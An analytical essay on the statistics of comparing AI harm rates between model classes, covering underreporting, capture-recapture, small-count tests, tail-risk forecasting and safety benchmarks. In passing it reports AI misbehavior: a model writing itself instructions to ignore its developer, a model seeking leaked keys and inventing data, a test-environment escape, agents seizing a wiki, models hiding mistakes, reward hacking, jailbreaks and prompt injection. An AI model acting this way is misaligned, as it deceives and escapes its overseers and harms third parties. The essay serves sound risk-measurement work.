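Suppose a flagged class and a reference group each cause 1,000 severe harms in the same amount of use. If people report 2% of the harms in both groups, an analyst sees about 20 reports for each and correctly concludes that the groups are similar. If people instead report 80% of the harms in the flagged class and 40% in the reference group, the analyst sees 800 and 400 reports. The analyst now has thirty times as many reports in total, but wrongly concludes, with great confidence, that the flagged class is twice as dangerous.

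Low reporting still hides how much harm there is. If only 2% of harm is reported in each group, both base rates and the difference between them look 50 times smaller than they are.

Reporting depends heavily on the kind of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. These disclosures were general warnings to investors, so the percentages don't measure how likely an incident is to be reported. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the actual incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found public responses from a developer or deployer for only 5.8% of the entries added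 to the AI Incident Database since its editors began tagging responses in 2023.

How much harm goes unreported also depends on who can see it. The provider of a closed model can search its logs and choose what to publish, whereas the developer of an open-weight model often has to wait for outsiders to find a problem. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that some of the most disturbing recent cases involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, had escaped its test environment came from cybersecurity researchers. We would expect closed models to feature in the most disturbing known cases if they were more dangerous, but also if their developers simply watched them more closely.

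Harms caused by AI agents are also hard to trace. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning. Without these records, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent caused the damage, and a report that doesn't identify the system can't be counted for either flagged or comparable models.

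### What OpenAI published, and when

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 illustrate how much a public record depends on the company. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six cases of misbehavior by OpenAI's models, which the company published on 16 September. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched GitHub for leaked access keys, then invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI published it.

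In other cases, outsiders were the first to report an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after third parties had reported it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring. Company officials had known about the takeover and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

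OpenAI warned that the six cases did not cover all it knew and should not be taken as evidence of how often such behavior occurs. Most of the six also seem to have harmed nobody outside the company.

The company has since set deadlines for publishing cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Simple cases should appear within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, so incidents that harm outsiders may well be published last.

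Publicity about one company can also prompt disclosures from others. According to Matias and Zhang, other developers searched for similar incidents after OpenAI's July announcement and found some. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Monthly disclosures would have risen sharply that summer even if the models were behaving no worse than before.

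Regulators may hold a more complete record than the public. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports, citing Reuters, that both companies told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them. But Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that don't, so voluntary disclosure penalises openness to some extent. Even a provider that wanted to report everything would miss some harms. Several of OpenAI's cases involved models hiding their mistakes, and Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, can encourage models to mislead investigators.

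### Correcting for late reports

Some missing reports are merely late, and these are the easiest to correct for. Let F(t) be the share of reports that arrive within time t of the harm, among all those that will ever arrive. Then

estimated count = reports so far / F(t)

If 6 reports of last month's harms have arrived and 40% of reports normally arrive within a month, the estimated total is 6 / 0.4 = 15. Public-health agencies use this method, called *nowcasting*, to estimate current cases of a disease.

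Reporting delays can differ greatly between classes. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the average delay was 170 days for autonomous-car incidents, while the median was one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. An average and a median are not directly comparable, but with a gap this large, a comparison using recent months would probably make autonomous cars look safer than they are.

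The correction fails if reporting delays change. Suppose OpenAI used to publish 10% of its cases within a month, and new deadlines raise that to 60%. Six cases published within a month would then imply a total of 10, but an analyst using the old figure would estimate 60. When F(t) is very small, dividing by it also makes the estimate rise sharply with one extra report. Leaving out the most recent year avoids most of these problems but ignores the newest models. Neither approach counts harms that are never reported.

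### Comparing one kind of harm with another

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors report only some side effects, and regulators often don't know how many patients took the drug. One method they use is the *reporting odds ratio*, which compares the mix of harms in two sets of reports. Here is a hypothetical case:

| | Reports of lost data | Reports of other harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 30 | 60 |
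| Chatbots | 10 | 90 |

reporting odds ratio = (30 / 60) / (10 / 90) = 4.5

Exposure cancels, because using agents more would increase both numbers in the first row. So does a general tendency to report more about agents, or to report lost data more readily than other harms. If these are the only differences in reporting, then

reporting odds ratio = rate ratio for lost data / rate ratio for other harms

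The reporting odds ratio of 4.5 therefore measures lost data only relative to other harms. If agents cause other harms half as often as chatbots, their true rate ratio for lost data is 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. If they cause other harms a tenth as often, it is 0.45, which means agents lose data less often than chatbots. A class that caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its reference group would have a reporting odds ratio of 1. The crash shares in Jang's study of driverless cars have the same limitation.

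An analyst can get closer to a true rate ratio by choosing, for comparison, a second harm that the flagged feature shouldn't affect. For open-weight models, this might be offensive replies to ordinary questions, if releasing the weights didn't change how often those occur. The rate ratio for that harm would then be close to 1, and the reporting odds ratio would be close to the rate ratio of interest. Such a harm is hard to find because people can alter almost anything about an open-weight model.

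The method also fails when a warning about one particular harm makes people more likely to report it. If newspapers run stories about agents deleting data, people may report those losses three times as often while reporting everything else as before. The ratio in the example would then rise from 4.5 to 13.5, even though the losses were no more common. Using only reports from before the warning avoids this, if there are enough of them.

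### Overlapping databases

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many harms are missing from every database. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For harms, the two catches are two databases. If database A lists n_A harms, database B lists n_B, and m appear in both, then m / n_B estimates the share of all harms that A finds, and

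estimated total = n_A × n_B / m

The method works if the two databases find harms independently of each other. Imagine that AI models cause 400 severe harms in a year and newspapers cover 100 of them. A news-based database lists 60 of those 100. The estimate then depends on what we compare it with:

| Second source | Harms listed | Also in the first database | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
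| Insurance claims, unrelated to news coverage | 100 | 15 | 400 |
| Another news-based database, compiled separately | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| A news-based database that copies many entries from the first | 50 | 45 | 67 |

Insurance claims give the correct total, 400. The separate news database gives 100, which is only the number of harms in the news. Neither database could have found the other 300. Copying lowers the estimate further, to 67. The two databases list 65 different harms between them, so the analyst would conclude that they had found nearly all the harms, although they had found only about a sixth.

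In general, if a and b are a harm's chances of entering the two databases,

estimated total ≈ true total × (average of a × average of b) / average of (a × b)

When the same harms are easy for both databases to find, the last average is large and the estimate is too low. In the second row of the table, the estimate is 400 × (0.15 × 0.125) / 0.075 = 100.

The existing AI databases have this problem. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, and found 9,001 distinct incidents. All three rely mainly on news, so their overlap could help to estimate how many AI incidents appear in the press, but not how many happen. With three databases, an analyst can adjust for some of the dependence between pairs, but still can't count harms that had no chance of entering any of them.

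The method could also show a difference between two equally dangerous classes. If each class caused 400 harms, and newspapers covered 200 from the flagged class and 100 from the reference group, estimates based on separate news databases would be about 200 and 100. The corrected ratio would be about 2, the same as the uncorrected ratio, although the true ratio is 1.

Other errors push the estimate up. If two sources describe the same harm so differently that nobody recognises the match, m is too small. Missing 5 of the 15 matches in the first row would raise the estimate from 400 to 600. The estimate also rises when one database leaves out cases that another already lists. OpenAI's September list contained only new cases, so it was bound to overlap little with what outsiders had already published. Chance adds uncertainty too, and with 15 matches the 95% range for the total is roughly 240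 to 530.

Aviation is better suited to the method because people in different jobs report the same events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. For AI, insurers, hospitals and companies that repair damaged computer systems could provide similar overlapping reports if they recorded which AI system was involved.

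### Bounds on the ratio

When no correction is believable, an analyst can still work out how far unequal reporting could have distorted the result. Let r be the flagged class's reporting probability divided by the reference group's. Then

true rate ratio = observed rate ratio / r

Suppose the observed ratio is 3 and experts agree that r lies between 0.5 and 4. The true ratio is then between 3 / 4 = 0.75 and 3 / 0.5 = 6, so the flagged class could be safer or much more dangerous. It is more dangerous only if r is below 3. Experts can usually judge whether r could be as high as 3 more easily than they can estimate its exact value.

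For open-weight and closed models, a sensible range for r has to include values above and below 1, because missing logs make r smaller and extra attention from journalists makes it larger.

Collecting more reports helps surprisingly little. Uncertainty factors like those of Mengesha and colleagues combine as follows if the errors are independent:

ln u = √((ln u_chance)² + (ln u_reporting)²)

If chance makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and reporting makes it uncertain by a factor of 4, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 4.2. Ten times as many reports would reduce it only to 4.0.

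A minimum for the reference group's reporting probability is more useful. The flagged class's reporting probability can't exceed 1, so r can't exceed 1 / p₀, and

true rate ratio ≥ observed rate ratio × p₀

If people reported at least 91% of severe harms, the share estimated for wildlife collisions, unequal reporting alone could not produce an observed ratio above 1.1. If we knew only that people report at least 2% of the severe harms closed AI models cause, unequal reporting alone could still produce an observed ratio of 40.

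## How many events does a comparison need?

Even with complete records, two equally dangerous classes will usually have different numbers of severe harms in any given year by chance. If people use both classes equally, it takes roughly 70 severe harms in total to detect reliably that one class causes them twice as often as the other, and roughly 30 to detect a threefold difference. A class with no recorded harms may still be dangerous if people haven't used it much. Catastrophes are too rare to compare this way, and the forecasts researchers have tested so far predict how models behave rather than how much harm results.

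### Chance in small counts

The standard model for rare events is the *Poisson distribution*, which assumes that harms occur independently and at a steady rate. If a class has base rate b and exposure E, the expected number of harms is μ = b × E, and the probability of seeing exactly k harms is

P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

A class that averages 4 severe harms a year will have one or none in about 9% of years, without becoming any safer.

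The same formula gives a range for the long-run average behind an observed count, as it did for Waymo's 64 crashes:

| Harms observed | 95% interval for the long-run average |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving it takes about four times as many events.

### The exact test for two rates

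Suppose the flagged class has x₁ harms in exposure E₁, the reference group has x₀ in E₀, and the true rate ratio is R. Once we know the total, n = x₁ + x₀, each of those harms belongs to the flagged class with probability

π = R × E₁ / (R × E₁ + E₀)

The flagged class's count therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability π. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives this result for two equal rates. The base rate cancels out, so the test works the same way whether harm occurs once per thousand sessions or once per billion.

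Take a hypothetical comparison with equal exposure, 6 harms in the flagged class and 2 in the reference group. The observed ratio is 3. If the classes were equally dangerous, π would be 1/2, and the chance of 6 or more of the 8 harms falling in the flagged class would be

(28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.145

If the two classes were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 29% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.29). The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.54 to 30, so the flagged class could be anywhere from about half to 30 times as dangerous as the other class.

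With 2 harms in the reference group, the flagged class would need 10 for the p-value to fall below 5%. With five or fewer harms in total, the p-value could not fall below 5% however the harms were split between the two groups.

Individual chatbot self-harm cases in the AI Incident Database also rose from 2 to 6 between the two years, but estimated use tripled, so the estimated rate per conversation stayed the same. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two years' rates is 0.18 to 10, so these cases are compatible with either a large fall or a large rise in the rate.

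The exact test is conservative when there are few events. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* compared five methods of calculating the interval, and the exact method consistently gave the widest one. By 60 cases, all five intervals were very similar.

### How many events are enough

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Let π₀ be the flagged class's expected share of the harms if the classes are equally dangerous, and π₁ its expected share at the true ratio. For 80% power at the 5% level, the total number of events needed is about

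n = [1.96 × √(π₀(1 − π₀)) + 0.84 × √(π₁(1 − π₁))]² / (π₁ − π₀)²

| True rate ratio | Events needed, equal exposure | Events needed, flagged class has 10% of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 950 | 2,400 |
| 1.5 | 195 | 425 |
| 2 | 70 | 125 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |

The 8 harms in the example would be far too few. Even if the true ratio were 3, the p-value would be below 5% only 10% of the time, when all 8 harms fell in the flagged class. A result from so few harms that is not statistically significant is therefore very weak evidence that the two classes are equally safe.

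Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same figure for tests of models, a total of about 70 failures. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model, which would produce about 47 failures in one model and 23 in the other. Severe harms in real use are presumably much rarer. If the reference group caused one severe harm per million sessions and the flagged class caused two, an analyst would need about 23 million sessions from each.

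A comparison needs fewer events when the reference group is very large. When that group's rate is known almost exactly, as it is for human drivers, about 24 events in the flagged class are enough to detect a rate twice as high.

### When nothing has happened

A class with no recorded harms still has an upper bound on its rate. If each use causes severe harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no harm in N uses is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance only 5%:

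(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

By the *rule of three*, ten million sessions without a severe harm rule out rates above about 0.3 per million. If the reference group's rate is 0.1 per million, that record is only weak evidence of a lower rate, because a class with the same rate as the reference group would have no severe harms in ten million sessions 37% of the time.

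Kaur also calculates how much a test with no failures should change our beliefs. Suppose we are unsure whether a model fails once per 1,000 prompts or once per 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the odds of the higher rate fall by only 23%. It takes 1,386 prompts without a failure to halve those odds, and 4,602 to cut them to a tenth.

The rule fails if the uses are not independent. In a dental study by Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, staff contacted parents after 8,548 varnish treatments and found no harm caused by the varnish. If the treatments were independent, the upper bound would be 0.035%. But each child had about four treatments, and a child who tolerates one will probably tolerate the next. If each child's treatments always had the same outcome, the bound would be 0.148%.

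A common correction multiplies the bound by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of uses in a group and ρ is the correlation between uses in the same group. In AI use, these groups can be very large. If ten million clean sessions came from 1,000 companies with 10,000 sessions each, a correlation of 0.01 within each company would raise the bound about a hundredfold, from 0.3 to 30 per million. The correction is approximate, but it suggests that a long record from a few customers may prove little.

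The rule also gives a weaker bound when some harms go unnoticed. If only 5% of harms are noticed, the bound rises from 3/N to 60/N. Garcia and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using only the treatments for which they had reached a parent, not all 10,249.

The upper bound is also not an estimate of the rate. A class with no harms in one million sessions has an upper bound of 3 per million, while a class with 50 harms in 100 million sessions has an observed rate of 0.5 per million. Ranking the classes by these numbers would make the first look worse only because people have used it less.

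### Borrowing information from other classes

Bayesian methods make estimates for sparse classes more stable by combining their data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible beforehand. For Poisson counts, a gamma distribution is convenient because it works like earlier data: a harms in c sessions. After x new harms in E sessions,

estimated rate = (a + x) / (c + E)

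Suppose a new agent product causes 2 severe harms in its first million sessions, while similar products cause 0.5 per million. These numbers, like the priors below, are hypothetical. A prior equivalent to seeing 2 harms in 4 million sessions gives an estimate of (2 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.8 per million, which is much closer to the similar products' 0.5 than to the observed 2.

Someone who already considers the product dangerous would choose a different prior and reach a different conclusion:

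| Prior assumption | a | c | Estimated rate per million | Probability that the rate is more than twice that of similar products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to other products | 2 | 4 million | 0.8 | 27% |
| Four times as dangerous | 4 | 2 million | 2.0 | 92% |
| Almost no assumption | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 85% |

All three rows use the same two harms, so the estimates differ only because of their priors. With 200 harms in 100 million sessions, the three estimates would lie between 1.9 and 2.0. An analyst with only a few events should show the results under several priors.

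Drug regulators routinely use this kind of *shrinkage*. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the US Food and Drug Administration and the centre that analyses the World Health Organization's database adopted Bayesian methods because simpler ratios were unstable at low counts. These organizations can compare many drugs and side effects to see how much rates typically vary. But only a handful of AI classes have been flagged, and pulling one class's estimated rate towards the average assumes that the class resembles the others, which is the point in dispute.

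### Why catastrophes are different

A single catastrophe can do more damage than all the other severe harms combined. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a severe incident costing more than x is

P(cost > x) = ($1 million / x)^1.1

Half of incidents then cost less than $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million. Half of the expected damage comes from incidents above $1 billion, which make up about one in 2,000. A record of 100 incidents has a 5% chance of including even one that large. If the flagged class produced these losses five times as often as the reference group, 100 incidents from each would probably not reveal the difference.

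Victims can also come in clusters. One attacker, for example, was behind the break-ins at several South Korean banks. Suppose 60 companies suffer breaches through models in the flagged class and 20 through models in the reference group, with equal exposure. The exact test gives a p-value below 1 in 100,000. But if each attacker's campaign hit ten companies, there were only 6 campaigns against 2, and counting campaigns instead of companies gives a p-value of 0.29 again.

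When the number of victims varies between campaigns, an analyst can use a *compound Poisson* model, in which campaigns occur at random and each has a random number of victims. *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* derives intervals from this model for injury deaths. Such intervals are of little use with only a few campaigns, because the largest campaign may not have happened yet.

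Past rates are a poor guide when models gain new capabilities. If older models could not plan a long attack, we can learn almost nothing from their clean record about a model that can. Combining the records makes the new model look better tested than it is. Suppose AI models have run for 300 million sessions without a catastrophe, and the newest model accounts for 3 million of them. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01 catastrophes per million sessions for the whole record, but 1 per million for the new model.

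### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures before they happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a test query has some probability of producing a dangerous response even if none appears in the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate that probability, p, for each test query.
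2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = Aψ + B, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + B) / A.

They tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a particular output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a chosen probability were better, with an average error of six- or sevenfold. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, not of every dangerous answer. The queries used to make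 the forecasts came from the same source as those used to check them.

The method did worse on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts written by real users and forecast the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This may be because the highest risks rise faster than a straight line predicts, or because the test set lacks some rare, dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. They propose training models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

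The probability of a harmful response to a single query is easier to estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful responses more often, then weighting each response by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's probability of a harmful response is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method could estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples. But rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to ordinary users.

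*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating the probability of even rarer events, using small models and outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often returned zero because they found no input that triggered the output, while another tended to overestimate the probability.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its models would misbehave with the rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made these forecasts by taking conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the misbehavior. Across three releases, the forecasts differed from the later rates by an average factor of 1.75. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a minor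 deception in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. This method could still miss failures that arise only when people start asking a new model for things earlier models could not do.

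## Can safety tests stand in for records of harm?

Safety tests can only partly replace records of harm, because they measure how often a model fails when testers put it in a dangerous situation, not how often such situations arise in ordinary use or how much damage follows. In published tests, open-weight models generally fail more often than the best closed models, but some closed models also fail very often.

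### Why tests are attractive

A tester can give every model the same tasks, so differences in task, language or user can't explain the results. The tester also decides how many trials to run and sees how each one ends, so exposure is known and the reporting probability is 1. A hard enough test will produce many failures, even from a model that has no users yet, so the tester doesn't have to wait for rare accidents.

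In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published the results of 1,500 attacks on each of four closed models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that overcome a model's refusals for more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Incident records would be unlikely to show such clear differences between four models.

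If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol below 0.2%. But FAR.AI assembled them all from one set of known techniques, so they are not fully independent, and a new technique could succeed more often.

### From a failed test to a severe harm

Before a weakness found in a test can cause severe harm, someone has to attempt the attack, or the dangerous situation has to arise by accident. The model has to fail, any safeguards around it have to fail too, and the failure has to do serious damage. As an equation:

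severe harms per session = a × f × s × d

Here a is the number of attempts or dangerous situations per session, f is the chance that the model fails in one, s is the chance that the safeguards around it don't stop the failure, and d is the chance that severe damage follows. A test of the model alone estimates only f. The rate ratio for severe harm is the product of all four ratios:

rate ratio = (a₁ / a₀) × (f₁ / f₀) × (s₁ / s₀) × (d₁ / d₀)

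Suppose a flagged model fails a test ten times as often as its reference model. If attackers target it a fifth as often, and each success is half as likely to do severe damage, the rate ratio for severe harm is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If attack rates and the chance of severe damage are the same for both models, but outer safeguards stop 80% of the reference model's failures and the flagged model has no such safeguards, the ratio is 10 × 5 = 50.

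For deliberate misuse, a depends partly on f, because people who want help with a crime tend to choose a model that gives it. FAR.AI points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. A model that fails twice as often in tests might therefore be involved in far more than twice as much misuse. This doesn't apply to accidents, such as an agent deleting a user's files, because people don't seek out models that cause them.

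Many test failures would not count as severe harm even in real use. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a test of closed models by the technology company Cisco, found that single-message attacks succeeded most often for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scores answers to sensitive biology questions for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts as a failure.

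Public records also rarely show demonstrated weaknesses causing harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 285 records of research demonstrations and of flaws that researchers reported to companies. Only 5 of these involved harm to a real party. A later attack using the same flaw can get its own record, so these figures don't measure the share of flaws that eventually cause harm.

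OpenAI's simulations, which started from past conversations with users, gave some idea of how its models would behave after release. But most safety tests use prompts chosen for difficulty. Conley and Chang warn that their failure rates are not estimates of how often real-world incidents happen.

### Differences within each class

The AI security company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks, including two that matter particularly for agents. One measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The other measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email or a website. The published results include:

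| Test | Model | Weights | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| | xAI Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, up to 15 attacks | Google Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
| | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% |
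| | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
| | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% |

iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, and that those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. But the two worst closed models in the table cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Knowing that a model is closed therefore tells a buyer little about how often it will cheat. Google also has models at both ends of the table, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result from the same developer on another.

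Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model had the worst prompt injection score.

Gray Swan argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher (TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). July's attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to cheat on a test, is one example. Gray Swan also wants cheating rates very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. Given a hypothetical 50 chances a day, a model would cheat about once every two and a half days at a rate of 0.8%, and about 31 times a day at 62.8%. Most of that cheating would presumably do little damage.

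The number of attempts in a test can change the ratio between two models enormously. If each of Gray Swan's 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, a single attack would work about 17% of the time on Nemotron and 0.16% of the time on Gemini 4 Argon:

| Attacks allowed | Nemotron | Gemini 4 Argon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 0.16% | 112 |
| 15 | 94.3% | 2.3% | 41 |
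| 200 | 100% | 27% | 3.7 |

Only the middle row is a test result. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the cumulative success rate would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked on the same model.

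Developers' own scores are hard to compare because their tests differ. VentureBeat gives the example of a robustness score of 0.963, which covers known attacks in one setting, and an attack success rate of 31.5%, which comes from 129 browser environments and an attacker that adapted during the test.

Cisco has tested both open and closed models, but in separate studies. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, attacked eight open-weight models with single messages and with longer conversations. The study had no closed reference group. All four of its authors worked at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the paper recommends such products to its readers. Cisco's study of 15 closed models followed in May 2026:

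| Attack success rate | Eight open-weight models | 15 closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single message, range | 6% to 22% | 2% to 65% |
| Conversation, range | 26% to 93% | 8% to 88% |
| Conversation, average across models | 64% | 28% |

Dividing the averages gives a ratio of 2.3, but the studies used different prompts and the closed models were mostly newer. On single-message attacks, the worst closed model did much worse than the worst open one. Settings also mattered. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversation attacks from 88% to 43%, a larger difference than that between the two averages.

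An average across models also gives a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one. In the study by Chang and colleagues, conversation attacks succeeded 40% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 93% of the time on Mistral Large 2. If these were the only open-weight models and gpt-oss-20b had 90% of the use, the class's rate weighted by use would be 45%. The rate would be 87% if Mistral Large 2 had 90% of the use instead.

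Many models in a flagged class have no public test results, so results for a few prominent models may not describe the rest of the class. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run private tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers.

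### Choosing the reference models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show how much the results depend on the reference group. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

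MeriTalk noted that the reference group did not include xAI's Grok. It also had no Google model. Some Grok and Gemini models did badly in the FAR.AI and Cisco tests, so leaving them out probably widened the gap. If the 8% was a simple average of four models, adding a fifth that answered 90% of the requests would have raised the American average to 24% and cut the ratio from about 12 to about 4. DeepSeek would still have done worse, but the result would have been weaker evidence about American models in general.

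The evaluation also had a political purpose. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says it shows that "American AI dominates". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that CAISI turned open science into a security scare, and notes that CAISI's report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models. That is a fair objection to treating the models as sabotaged, but it doesn't explain away the hijacking results, because an agent can be easy to hijack even if nobody intended it to be.

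Because gpt-oss is itself an open-weight model, the DeepSeek evaluation compared countries, not open and closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used only closed American models as references in its safeguard tests, and its results were more mixed:

- **Hijacking:** none of 31 publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.
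- **Hacking:** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of 10 longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software.
- **Biology:** it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

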